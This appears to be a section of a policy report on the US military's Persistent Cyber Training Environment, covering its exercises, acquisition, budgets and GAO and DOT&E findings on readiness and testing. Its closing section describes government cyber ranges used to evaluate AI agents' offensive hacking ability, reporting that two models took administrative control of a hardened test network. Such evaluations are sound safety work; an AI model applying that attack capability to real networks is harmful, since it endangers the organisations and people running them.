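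Cyber Flag, Cyber Command's largest annual exercise, first used the platform in June 2020. The 2022 exercise ran from July 20 to August 12 at a Cyber Command facility in Columbia, Maryland, and remotely in five countries across nine time zones. Ryan (2022), in *PEO STRI's Persistent Cyber Training Environment Utilized During Cyber Flag 2022 Exercise*, counted 17 teams from Cyber Command, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US Postal Service. Their live opponents had substantial experience attacking networks, and the graders used one scale for American and foreign teams. This was a much harder trial of the platform than Cyber Forge. The Army's program staff led the support and monitored the system throughout, so the exercise was not self-service.

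Australia has since made PCTE its main training platform for cyber operators. In October 2024 the Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported on Cyber Sentinels, a mission rehearsal in Canberra in which 77 people from Australia's Cyber Command worked with 100 from its Five Eyes intelligence partners, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. A team leader said his unit could use its own field equipment inside the training environment. Colonel Hamish Ashman, who directed the country's joint cyber projects, valued access to a large catalog of American training. A small cyber force has few people to spare for writing scenarios, so the catalog may be more useful to it than the servers.

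### What the platform does not solve

Somebody still has to write the scenarios. Sean Donnelly, whose company sells them, said during Cyber Forge that busy teams did not have time to do it. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a good scenario takes 400 hours to write and each team that uses it needs another 20 hours of support. Sharing one scenario among 20 teams would take 40 hours a team, compared with 420 if each team wrote its own.

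Sharing scenarios has a limit, however, because a team that has caught an intruder knows where to look the next time. Teams that practice on a new case every month need 12 scenarios a year, whether ten teams share the library or a hundred. Writers can reuse a network by changing the intruder's route. They also have to keep answers from spreading between teams, especially if a scenario is used for certification.

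Classified scenarios are harder to share. A scenario based on recent intelligence about a foreign hacking group normally has to be classified at the same level as that intelligence, so someone must write a version without the sensitive details before an uncleared trainee or an ally can use it. The classified installations also seem to have lagged behind. In March 2024 Cyber Command was still planning to bring its new expandable servers to the secret and top secret levels, while it was enlarging its existing unclassified platforms. The goal of letting anyone log on from anywhere is fully met only for unclassified training.

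Industrial equipment is a partial exception to the platform's self-service model. Officials said in late 2021 that PCTE could imitate industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure as well as office networks. Defenders can learn to recognize a malicious command on a virtual controller, but they won't see what the command does to a real turbine. Physical equipment has to connect from outside, and units may need the program office's help with that. This fits the platform's design, which treats every outside connection as an exception to the rule that nothing leaves the event plane.

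American teams also still use other ranges for this kind of work. In May 2026, according to the Department of War's *Sword 26* (2026), US soldiers defended simulated power and rail networks against Estonian forces on a range in Tallinn. The main purpose of the exercise was to practice with an ally, so the choice of range is only weak evidence of a gap in PCTE.

The test ranges still handle tests of new weapons. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* describes PCTE as a platform for keeping operators ready and rehearsing missions. Cyber Command scheduled two major versions of PCTE a year from 2024 through 2026. Frequent updates help trainees keep up with new threats, but they would make it harder to compare a test with a later repeat, because testers need conditions to stay the same between trials. The Army project office that managed PCTE in 2019 also managed the National Cyber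 Range but kept the two separate.

The platform also needs a lot of human support. By August 2025 users had submitted more than 54,000 help desk tickets. If most came after the platform's launch in February 2020, that is about 800 a month. The total partly reflects heavy use and includes routine account requests. But the Army called the help desk "manually intensive" and admitted that new users had trouble finding instructions. Some pages in the platform's wiki were out of date.

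### AI features in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the Army asked companies to build an AI help desk for the platform. It wanted a chatbot that could answer common questions, sort tickets, send difficult ones to the right specialist and serve between 250 and 1,000 users at once. The chatbot also had to be able to discard outdated information, such as advice about features the Army had removed. The Army scheduled demonstrations for early November 2025 and kept the option of buying all, some or none of the products.

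Plans for fiscal 2026 went further. HigherGov's summary of the budget request, *Cyber Training Environment (CTE)*, lists automation and AI for building ranges, imitating users and their traffic, and running the opposing force. It also mentions additional cloud capacity and commercial data centers, which would shorten delays for distant users. Better traffic and a more responsive opponent would address two of the platform's weakest points, if they work. The budget plans do not show that these features reached users.

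The Australian account of Cyber Sentinels credits "AI-enabled training aids" with making the exercise more realistic, but does not explain what the aids did. Any AI running on the main PCTE installations was probably modest, because as of August 2025 they had no graphics processors, the chips that large AI models normally need.

Hardware will also affect what the new features can do. The event plane has no internet connection, and the Army required the help desk chatbot to work without a commercial cloud. A capable automated opponent would probably also have to run on the platform's own chips, with a separate set at each classification level. The Army said it could adjust the hardware as needed.

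## How the training environment was bought and developed

Congress ordered the Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE) in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016, and the Army began the program in 2016. The Army's Program Executive Office for Simulation, Training, and Instrumentation, which acquires simulators and training software, bought it for all the services. The Army said in its May 2017 budget papers that the existing arrangements were inadequate because Cyber Command's platform could not run all year and served mainly major exercises such as Cyber Flag, and because each service had built its own training environment, with no common tools or content.

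The department based its approach on a study of range options dated November 17, 2015. This is probably the study whose final report was still missing when the Inspector General's auditors finished their work in August 2015.

### The plan of 2017

The department planned to spend about $310 million of research money on PCTE from fiscal 2017 through 2022, plus $65 million for operations and equipment, for a total of about $375 million. A few months earlier, DOT&E had reported a share of the range budget for PCTE equivalent to at least $500 million. DOT&E and the Army may have counted different things, or the department may have trimmed the program in between. Any cut came early, because the forecasts for fiscal 2019 through 2022 were the same in the Army's March 2019 budget papers.

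The first year's budget looks like a placeholder. It allotted $10.5 million for event management software and exactly $10 million each for practice networks, connections and training sites. The fiscal 2018 request dropped the training sites, and its uneven amounts for the rest look more like estimates.

The 2017 plan was to link existing cyber ranges in a cloud network so that PCTE's users could train on those ranges' environments without copying them. The Army instead built PCTE with its own servers in several data centers and its own library of scenarios, though it can also connect to other ranges. This was better for easing the shortage of range time, because links alone would have sent more users to ranges such as Orlando, which was already running above its original capacity.

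The Army planned a short schedule. In fiscal 2017 it would buy and test prototype software for managing events. In fiscal 2018 it would combine the prototypes into one platform and deliver it to the services' cyber commands. In fiscal 2019 it would hold a full competition and award a contract for further development and support. The program lost time at the start because the stopgap budget law for fiscal 2017 delayed new programs.

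### Prototypes from many companies

The Army bought prototypes from several companies instead of hiring one to build the whole platform. It used other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules and suit companies that do not normally work for the Pentagon. The Army's training office planned five contests, called Cyber Innovation Challenges, in which companies demonstrated working products. After the first, it made awards on June 7, 2018, to ManTech, Circadence, Metova CyberCENTS and SimSpace, according to Defense Daily.

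Government staff then had to make the products work together. In most large defense programs, a prime contractor does this and is responsible for the result. With PCTE, if one company's network builder did not work with another company's scoring tool, the Army had to resolve the problem.

The work of connecting products can grow faster than the number of products. Among four products, six pairs may need to exchange data, and among ten, 45 may. A shared interface reduces this to one connection per product, but somebody has to define the interface and make the companies follow it.

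The Army kept ManTech on for another phase of the prototype, according to *US Army Selects Mantech Team to Develop Next Phase*, an announcement by the subcontractor Aptima. ManTech added three companies: Aptima to work on assessing trainees, one with expertise in cyberattacks, and one to build dashboards. The team worked alongside the government's integration staff.

The Army got software to users quickly. It held the Cyber Anvil trial in February 2019, eight months after the first awards, and the Navy ran its Cyber Forge exercise on a prototype that June. Users could find faults before the Army committed to a long contract, and the Army could drop a weak product without stopping the program.

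### A working platform by 2020

The Pentagon's requirements board approved the written requirements on November 4, 2019, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Budget Estimates* (2023). On December 6 the program passed Milestone B, the decision that lets a defense program formally begin development. Teams had already been trying out prototypes for most of a year, and the Army delivered a working version to Cyber Command in February 2020.

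The 2017 plan promised the services an integrated platform in fiscal 2018. PCTE missed that deadline by four months if the Cyber Anvil trial counts as delivery, and by 17 months if only the handover to Cyber Command does. I would not make much of the difference, since a trial with the vendors on hand was a partial delivery.

The first large use came in June 2020 with Cyber Flag 20-2. The exercise connected users in five countries and produced heavy data traffic, according to GAO's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture Would Benefit from Defined Goals and Governance* (2020). Pandemic restrictions, which kept GAO's own auditors from traveling that year, made a platform that people could reach from their home bases more useful than it would have been a year earlier.

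U.S. Cyber Command says PCTE met the force's critical need for standardized training with version 2, released between July and September 2020. Cyber Flag had therefore used an earlier version, which the command did not yet consider sufficient.

### An architecture drawn afterward

Cyber Command introduced the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, its plan for linking its cyber systems, in early 2019, when PCTE was about three years old. GAO reported in November 2020 that three of the plan's four programs (PCTE, a data platform and a command-and-control system) had been in development before the command began to link them. The fourth, a common platform for launching cyber operations, started later, in May 2020.

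As of August 2020, the architecture consisted of a diagram. Cyber Command officials told GAO that it was only loosely an architecture and more of an idea for bringing purchases together. They said its main purpose was to let the systems work with one another, but the command had not set goals for how they should do so.

Cyber Command wanted its data platform to search information from many sources, which requires each source to label its data in the same way. The command had not chosen the labels. Staff from the different programs met informally to discuss such standards, in what they called a "coalition of the willing", but each program was still working out on its own how to connect to the others.

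A month after Cyber Flag, a trial linked PCTE to the data platform and the command-and-control system. This is consistent with GAO's account, because engineers can connect systems by hand for one trial. Without common standards, they may have to repair the connection whenever one of the programs releases new software, and the data platform was getting a new increment every three months.

Cyber Command officials gave two reasons for the missing goals. Until 2018 the command had concentrated on building the Cyber Mission Force, which is a fair explanation for a late start. They also said that cyber techniques can change within hours or days, which makes requirements hard to set. This reason is less convincing because stable rules for exchanging data are more useful when tools change often. They let the command replace one tool without disturbing the rest.

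The command had set up an integration office in early 2020 and planned a second office to rank requirements across the programs, but it had not yet defined what either would do. Officials from several organizations, including users, told GAO that the lack of coordination was causing confusion in operations and uncoordinated purchases.

GAO recommended that the command define its goals for linking the systems and clarify the roles of the two offices. The Defense Department agreed with the first recommendation and partly agreed with the second, though GAO considered the department's plans consistent with both. By the time GAO published its report, the command had drafted a concept of operations for the architecture and reported progress on the offices. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which shared GAO's concern, had asked for a plan by December 1, 2020.

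U.S. Cyber Command had drafts at the end of 2020, and the most definite change of 2021 came in December, when Congress gave the command control of the money. Later budget papers contain more specific goals for PCTE. For fiscal 2025, the command's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2024) lists work on "mission threads", sequences of tasks that cross several systems, and names the four systems that PCTE must exchange data with. The command asked for $10.2 million for this work. In fiscal 2024 it was also still paying engineers to develop the architecture itself.

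GAO criticized Cyber Command and reported no fault in PCTE. Because of the pandemic, it used only unclassified sources, so its review did not cover any problems on the classified versions of the four systems.

### One contract worth up to $958 million

The large competitive contract planned for fiscal 2019 became Cyber TRIDENT, short for Cyber Training, Readiness, Integration, Delivery and Enterprise Technology. Defense Daily's *Army Seeks RFI To Inform Future Contract Efforts* reported that the Army had asked companies for technical ideas to shape a later PCTE contract. By November 2020, according to GAO, the expected award date had slipped to the second quarter of fiscal 2021 (January to March 2021). The Pentagon announced the award on November 30, 2021, eight months after that quarter ended and 26 months after the end of fiscal 2019.

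Five companies bid for the TRIDENT contract, and Cole Engineering Services of Orlando, a subsidiary of By Light Professional IT Services, won it. Cole had won another Army contract that June, worth up to $192.6 million, for simulation software (Leishman, 2021). Cole was not among the four companies that won the first prototype awards in 2018, so it took charge of combining work that others had started.

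The contract covers the training platform, its content, event support and the overall design, according to Defense Daily. Its $957.7 million value is a ceiling, equal to about $120 million a year until November 2029. The government commits money only when it places an order. PCTE is the main user, but other cyber programs can place orders too.

With a single contract, the Army can add a new tool by negotiating an order with Cole instead of running a new competition each time. DefenseScoop described this approach as more streamlined and expected it to bring new technology to cyber teams faster. However, it weakens competition, and once the Army had chosen Cole from five bidders, it had less leverage over the cost of each later order.

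Although PCTE has one main integrator, the Army kept some leverage by continuing to buy from other suppliers. In its fiscal 2024 budget request, U.S. Cyber Command planned to spend $63.7 million, about 55 percent of the program's research money, through TRIDENT and another 37 percent through other contracts.

The announcement described TRIDENT as a firm-fixed-price contract, under which the company bears the cost if the work takes longer than expected. HigherGov lists different terms for two of the largest recent orders. In September 2025 the Army ordered up to $51.6 million of added capacity at cost without a fee, and in March 2026 it ordered up to $62.4 million of support for running the platform at cost plus a fixed fee. Under both orders the government pays the company's costs, so it carries most of the risk that they rise.

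That is a reasonable choice for running a platform whose workload is hard to predict, but it means the fixed price in the 2021 announcement gives Congress little protection against cost growth on these orders. The operating order covers the equivalent of about 72 full-time staff for four years and eight months, at roughly $13 million a year. It runs to about November 2030, a year after the contract's stated completion date.

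### Cyber Command takes over the budget

Cyber Command set the requirements for PCTE from the start, but the money was in the Army's budget. In 2015 Congress authorized the command to make up to $75 million of its own purchases, but it relied on the military services for large systems. In 2020 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed lifting the limit, while warning that the command lacked the staff and expertise to manage large programs.

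Section 1507 of the defense act for fiscal 2022 gave Cyber Command responsibility for planning, requesting and spending the money for its main cyber systems. The act became law on December 27, 2021, four weeks after the Army had signed TRIDENT, an eight-year contract for PCTE. The services and DISA moved the money to the command in fiscal 2024. The Army's training office remained responsible for buying the platform, so the TRIDENT contract could continue.

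Cyber Command, the customer, now held the budget, an arrangement that the joint range body of 2014 never achieved for the four older ranges. If the command wanted school courses moved onto the platform, it could pay for the servers to run them.

The cost also rose sharply. The table compares forecasts of PCTE's research budget with later figures.

| Fiscal year | Forecast | Date of forecast | Later figure |
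|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $56.5 million | May 2017 | $56.1 million |
| 2024 | $56.0 million | March 2019 | $115.0 million |
| 2025 | $158.3 million | March 2023 | $149.1 million |
| 2026 | $127.0 million | March 2023 | $125.0 million |
| 2027 | $123.3 million | March 2023 | $120.8 million (requested) |

The research budget for fiscal 2024 was about double what the Army had forecast five years earlier. The two figures may not cover the same things, because the transfer combined money from several organizations. In the 2017 plan, the Army's separate operations budget for PCTE reached about $12 million a year. If all of that had moved into the new budget line, the forecast would rise to about $68 million, still $47 million less than the 2024 budget.

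Much of the rest was probably new work. U.S. Cyber Command wanted to bring the services' school courses onto the platform, expand training for individual qualifications and replace the servers with a design that could grow. The 2017 plan listed a "virtual classroom" but included none of this work on the same scale.

The command requested 37.7 percent more for fiscal 2025 than for the year before, and every category in its breakdown rose by that same percentage, from software features to testing. The written justifications give different reasons for the increases, such as more servers or more integration with other systems, but the amounts look as if someone multiplied the previous year's table by a single number. The breakdown therefore does not show where the additional money was to go.

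Since 2023, each figure has been within 6 percent of the forecast. If the Army spent what it planned from fiscal 2017 through 2023, research funding for PCTE through fiscal 2027 totals about $875 million, including the 2027 request. Cyber Command's four years account for about $510 million of that.

### Who runs it in 2026

Cyber Command sets the priorities and holds the budget. The Army's training office places the orders, as it did in March 2026, and Cole Engineering integrates the platform and supports its operation. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* lists PCTE as one of six elements of the command's architecture.

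The Army has also kept a small role in the funding. HigherGov's *Cyberspace Operations Forces and Force Support* shows a PCTE project in the Army's own research budget for fiscal 2026. The budget line containing it received $5.6 million that year, and the Army requested $22.9 million for fiscal 2027, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The line also pays for other Army cyber work, so PCTE's share of the requested increase is unclear.

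PCTE's share of Cyber Command's growing research budget fell from about 15 percent of spending in fiscal 2025 to about 7 percent of the request for fiscal 2027. In fiscal 2026 a separate budget law added $837 million to the command's research programs, and the Department of War planned to spend none of it on PCTE.

The balance of funding between training and testing has also reversed. In the fiscal 2017 budget, training took more than two-thirds of the money for cyber ranges. In fiscal 2026, PCTE received $125 million, while the budget line that includes the National Cyber Range Complex received about $440 million, $250 million of it from the separate law. That line also pays for a wider network and data tools, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the ranges.

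### Was it a troubled program?

PCTE had users in 2019 and hosted Cyber Command's largest annual exercise in 2020, so it was not "troubled" in the sense of spending years and large sums before anyone could use the result. It also compares well with the program for the command-and-control system, which the Air Force started in 2017. GAO found in 2020 that this program had not formally entered the acquisition process and would do most of its development from fiscal 2021 onward.

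The main contract and the cost forecast are the strongest evidence for the label. The contract came more than two years late, and in the meantime government staff had to keep integrating several companies' products. The 2019 forecast was too low by about half, though I think this reflects the Army's planning more than waste. Nobody had yet decided how much school training the platform would carry, and the Army left its forecast near $55 million a year.

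Version 9 may have been delayed. In March 2023 Cyber Command scheduled it for the second quarter of fiscal 2024. A year later it listed version 8 for that quarter and version 9 for the fourth. The dates for versions 11 and 13 did not change, so either the program expected to make up the lost time or the first schedule contained a mistake. A mistake is more likely, because the later dates fit a regular pattern of two versions a year.

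Some features promised early on have taken much longer than scheduled. The fiscal 2017 plan included an automated opponent "realistically tailored" to trainees. HigherGov's summary of the fiscal 2026 request still lists more automation of the opposing force among the planned improvements, though the goal has probably become more ambitious as AI has improved. The Army was also still looking for a better help desk five years after delivering the platform.

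## Evidence on whether readiness and testing improved

Research funding for PCTE will total about $875 million through fiscal 2027 if Congress grants that year's request. Supporters could defend this spending by claiming that people use the platform, that cyber teams are readier than before, or that the military tests its systems better. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a team that practices often can still lack half its specialists, and a fully staffed team can still receive poorly tested software.

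### How much people use the platform

The earliest figure comes from August 2020, when Colonel Tanya Trout, the outgoing director of the Joint Cyber Training Enterprise, told companies that the number of new PCTE accounts had doubled from March to May, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Trout gave no starting number, and the Army had delivered the platform only that February, so the doubling could have meant a few hundred more people or several thousand.

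The program reported almost 9,000 users across the services by early 2022, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2022). The first wave of the Cyber Mission Force was planned to have about 6,200 people, so the platform had probably spread beyond its main intended users. Program officials told GAO that they could recreate real attacks for training, such as the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers reached many organizations through one company's software.

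Later counts are hard to find. In April 2025 Mike Hudson, a senior training official at Cyber Command, told users that other combatant commands requested access every day. DefenseScoop quoted him calling US Transportation Command a critical user, but gave no totals.

A count of users also does not show how much they train. If 9,000 people each trained for one eight-hour day a year, the total would be 72,000 hours, and at one day a month it would be 864,000. Some of those hours would replace practice that units used to do on their own service's ranges, so they would not add to the force's training. The platform clearly has users, but public figures do not show how much more practice teams get because of it.

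### Certified teams without enough trained people

GAO's 2019 audit is the best independent evidence on readiness. Its fieldwork ran from August 2017 to November 2018, ending more than a year before the Army delivered PCTE, so it provides a baseline. The auditors studied Cyber Command's training standards, read the Joint Staff's quarterly readiness reports on 154 teams, and interviewed officials and team members from all four services. They did not test any teams. The public version omits the teams' readiness levels, so readers cannot tell how many teams "many" refers to.

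Cyber Command announced in May 2018 that all 133 teams had reached full operational capability, ahead of an October deadline. GAO found that by November many of them no longer had all their trained people and fell short of the command's readiness standards. Officials described readiness as "generally low".

A team reaches full operational capability once but must stay ready afterward. Cyber Command's leaders had ranked the deadline above readiness, and the services moved some people from one team to another. If a service moves ten qualified people from a certified team to one about to be examined, the number of certified teams can rise by one without any increase in the number of trained people. A team had to recertify early only after losing half its people, so a 39-person protection team could replace 19 members and remain certified.

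Officials also blamed slow security clearances and an operational workload that left teams little time to train.

More range capacity would not have filled an empty position or sped up a clearance. It might have eased the shortage of time to train, since a team with two free days can use a platform from its own base but cannot attend a distant two-week exercise. National Guard and Reserve members, who generally train one weekend a month and about two weeks a year, would probably have gained the most. GAO did not list a shortage of range time among the reasons teams fell below standard, but its audit was not about ranges, so the omission is weak evidence that the ranges were adequate. The causes it did list would have kept many teams below standard even with unlimited range time.

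Readiness was also improving before PCTE arrived. In December 2017, Cyber Command issued new reporting rules that tracked whether individuals were qualified, whether teams had completed their tasks in exercises or operations, and when each team was last formally evaluated. It also gave every member of the force a unique identifier, which made transfers between teams easy to see. GAO found improved staffing and training in the quarterly reports and therefore made no recommendation on readiness itself. Crediting PCTE with later gains requires separating its effect from this earlier trend.

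GAO's eight recommendations dealt with course schedules, staffing plans and assessors, and GAO has closed all of them as implemented. In one, GAO asked for a plan to establish independent assessors for team certification. The Defense Department responded with grading guides for Cyber Flag and Cyber Guard and an addendum to the manual for evaluating protection teams, and GAO accepted this. The guides should make grades more consistent, but they do not make graders independent of the team's own service.

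### Readiness since then

Cyber Command's chief, Rudd, told senators in 2026 that the force met readiness standards. He also reported that team staffing and training were improving and that the command's readiness system now sends data directly to the department-wide one. This is much better than what GAO found in 2018. However, Cyber Command sets the standards and grades its own force, and it issued another reporting procedure in February 2020, so "meeting standards" may not mean the same thing in 2018 and 2026.

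In January 2026 Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting commander of US Cyber Command, listed four problems for the Senate Armed Services Committee: duplicate training, uncompetitive and uneven pay, administrative burdens, and a pace of operations that put "unsustainable stress" on the force (*To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan*, 2026). He did not list range time. GAO had also listed the pace of operations as a problem more than seven years earlier.

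The department's remedy, Cyber Command 2.0, includes standard skills pay, longer careers in cyber work, a new training center, and a rotation that gives units a sustainable pace. The rotation may do more for training than new servers would. Raising the share of a 260-day working year that a team can spare for training from 5 to 15 percent would increase its training time from 13 days to 39.

The Defense Science Board's *Future Cyber Warfighting Capabilities of the Department of Defense* (2024) was harsher about the equipment, concluding that the limited capabilities of the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture were "insufficient to support USCYBERCOM assigned missions". Congress had asked for an evaluation of the architecture, with extra attention to PCTE and two other programs. The advisory panel blamed data scattered across separate systems, trouble hiring and keeping skilled people, and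 slow purchasing. Its public summary does not judge PCTE separately, and the panel relied on briefings rather than tests. But the panel's executive secretary and several of its advisers came from Cyber Command, so it was well placed to understand the systems.

### Whether the mission benefits

A Defense Department instruction of October 2020 created a faster route for buying software and required a Value Assessment of each program on that route. The program's sponsor, working with the program office and the users, judges how much the software has improved the mission and whether the improvement justifies the cost. The first assessment is due within a year of the first delivery, and later ones are due at least once a year.

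Cyber Command sponsors the programs in its architecture, but its officials thought the program offices had to request the assessments. The officials began scheduling them in September 2021, after GAO raised the matter. The assessment for the data platform ran two months late.

More importantly, the command had no outcome-based metrics, which measure the results a program is meant to produce. One program office tracked how often its software failed, which helped engineers find faults but did not measure whether cyber operations improved. GAO suggested the speed of operations as a better measure. For a training platform, an outcome-based metric would be the time a team needs to find an intruder, rather than the number of stored scenarios.

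Command officials said that they had no examples to copy, that the cyber mission kept changing, and that they could not easily separate a program's effect from the effects of new tactics or training. PCTE makes this last problem worse. If operations speed up after teams receive a new data platform and also practice more on PCTE, the command cannot tell from the speed alone which program caused the improvement. The command also lacked staff for this work. The office that coordinated the programs had seven people, and officials estimated that it needed about 55.

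The department agreed to develop outcome-based metrics and listed six categories: mission effectiveness, cost, workload, manpower, equipment and user adoption. Only mission effectiveness directly concerns how well the force performs. A training platform could save money and be widely used but still train people poorly.

Progress has since been slow. By September 2024 Cyber Command had an initial framework, and it expected to finalize the metrics in the last three months of 2025. GAO still listed its recommendation as open in November 2025, more than three and a half years after making it.

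GAO's recommendation did not cover PCTE because it applied only to programs on the software route. The Army was buying PCTE under the older process for major systems, so the platform needed no yearly Value Assessment. In 2022 officials were considering moving it to the software route from 2024. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 chapter introduces all the architecture's programs as software-route programs but then labels PCTE with a category from the older process, so PCTE has probably not moved to the software route. Cyber Command can still choose to assess PCTE, and it has strong reason to, because most of the spending on the platform has come since 2022.

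### Five years without a test of the linked systems

DOT&E has reported on the architecture every year. Its reports cover PCTE and the systems teams use in real operations, but not the weapons tests on the National Cyber Range Complex.

| Fiscal year | Steps toward testing | Operational test of the whole architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Working groups draft a test strategy | No plan and no test agency in charge |
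| 2022 | Services test individual programs | No plan or money |
| 2023 | Cyber Command picks a lead test agency and funds planning | First test planned for fiscal 2024 |
| 2024 | Cyber Command's planning events fall through | None |
| 2025 | DOT&E approves the test strategy | None |

In fiscal 2022, DOT&E asked Cyber Command to start regular tests in fiscal 2023. DOT&E has moved that date back by a year in each report since, most recently to fiscal 2026. It attributed the failure to start in fiscal 2024 to changes of leadership, the command's new budget duties and a lack of government test staff in the responsible office. The command had also not settled the requirements for the whole architecture, so testers had no agreed standard to test against.

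None of these obstacles is a shortage of range time, and a larger range would not have provided the missing requirements or staff. DOT&E did ask for investment in test infrastructure, and in fiscal 2022 it warned that the shortage of skilled cyber operators extended to this testing.

The programs also change faster than the services' test agencies can test them. With a new increment every three months, the data platform would change three times during ten months of test preparation. Operators or program managers sometimes ran their own checks before accepting new software. These checks can find faults quickly, and DOT&E planned to use data from several types of sources. But program managers who test a product have a reason to pass it.

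PCTE has a better testing record than the rest of the architecture. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E recorded that PCTE "conducted regular operational testing" and was also tested for resistance to cyberattack. The chapter gives no results for PCTE. DOT&E adds that some components had too little testing to judge whether they worked well in operations, but does not make clear whether PCTE was one of them.

Until fiscal 2024, DOT&E wrote that it lacked the data to assess the whole architecture or its components. The fiscal 2025 version of that statement mentions only the whole architecture. This may mean that the data on components have improved, or only that DOT&E shortened the wording.

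DOT&E has also asked Cyber Command every year since fiscal 2022 to use operational tests as evidence in the Value Assessments. In fiscal 2023 DOT&E noted that testers were sharing findings with the command's assessment team, but it repeated the request in both of the next two years.

### Fewer people to check

DOT&E, the office that supplies this evidence, has since shrunk. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian positions to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In his memo, Hegseth described the lost functions as redundant and projected savings of $300 million a year. The office then had 126 authorized positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems,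 watchdog warns* (2026).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed the effects from January to June 2026, using DOT&E's staffing data, documents and interviews.

| | Before the order | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |

DOT&E also cut the list of programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The programs removed had finished testing, been canceled or merged by the Pentagon, or no longer needed oversight in DOT&E's judgment. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per civilian position rose from about two to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A halt to one support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they had less space for classified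 work.

DOT&E's cyber assessors recovered from the cuts faster than most of the office, which limits the loss of evidence about commands' networks. But they may not replace the people who followed Cyber Command's software, because the reorganization eliminated a separate directorate for "net-centric" systems, which exchange data over networks. Still, DOT&E approved the architecture's long-delayed test strategy in the summer of 2025, after the cuts began.

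GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk that weapons with undocumented faults would reach troops. It did not identify a case where this had happened, and its evidence on workload came largely from staff who had just lost colleagues to the cuts. But its basic reasoning does not depend on their opinions, because fewer reviewers with less access to data will find fewer problems.

The cuts also make DOT&E's later reports harder to interpret. If DOT&E reports fewer cyber vulnerabilities or range shortages after fiscal 2025, the systems and ranges may have improved, or the office may have examined less. The absence of a capacity warning in its fiscal 2025 report is therefore even weaker evidence of improvement than it would have been a few years earlier. Congress asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected the office's work, due within 60 days of the fiscal 2026 appropriations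 law. DOT&E had not delivered it by May 2026.

### Data that would show a gain

To show that capacity had grown, Cyber Command would need to publish the number of PCTE events that teams requested, the number they held and the average wait between request and start. If teams hold more events and wait less, capacity has probably grown faster than demand, but if they hold more events and wait longer, demand has grown faster. If teams hold fewer events and wait less, users may have given up or gone elsewhere. The figures should cover each classification level separately, because spare room on the unclassified servers does not help a team that needs to rehearse a secret mission. The platform's scheduling software probably holds most of this information already.

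Measuring whether the platform improved readiness requires a record of each team's hours on it, the share of the team's positions filled by qualified people, and the team's score on a scenario that other teams also face. Comparing heavy users with light users would mislead, because fully staffed teams with time to spare are likely both to train more and to score higher. Cyber Command could avoid this problem by giving a randomly chosen half of its protection teams an extra practice event every quarter.

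Even this experiment would often miss small effects. The first wave had 68 protection teams, or 34 in each half. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two-thirds of teams fall within 10 points of the average. By a standard calculation, the comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of about seven points, but it would miss a three-point gain about three times in four. Repeating the scenarios over several years and adjusting for each team's earlier scores would help.

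For weapons testing, the useful record is each program's planned and actual cyber test dates and the reason for any delay. A test might be delayed because no range was free, no red team was available, or the program itself was late. More range capacity fixes only the first problem. DOT&E's reports from fiscal 2016 and 2017 attributed delays to red teams but did not count delays by cause.

Some of these figures, especially scores for individual teams, would have to stay classified, but yearly totals are less sensitive. In the mid-2010s the Pentagon published the Orlando range's event count and rate of use in unclassified budget papers, and it could do the same for PCTE.

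## Lessons for a shared national range to assess AI systems

Governments now use cyber ranges to test AI agents as well as people and weapons. An AI agent is a model that can run commands, read the results and choose its next step without a person directing it. Testers give the agent a goal on an emulated network and record how far it gets. They keep the agent on a closed network for the reasons the Orlando range's staff gave for human attackers, and because nobody knows beforehand what a new model will do.

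Testers used to rely on capture-the-flag puzzles, each of which tests one skill. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, Ghanem (2025) explained that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and left out the monitoring that an attacker meets on a real network. A model may complete every step separately and still fail to complete a sequence of thirty.

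Companies and governments use the results to decide how to release a model. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Checking that safely probably requires a range. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

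### The British test of December 2026

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest range in every run they completed. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defenses, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

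AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route planted by the designers. Zero Energy has no planted route, so the designers could not be sure that there was a way in. Until some model succeeds on such a range, a failure could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that there is no way in.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
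| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

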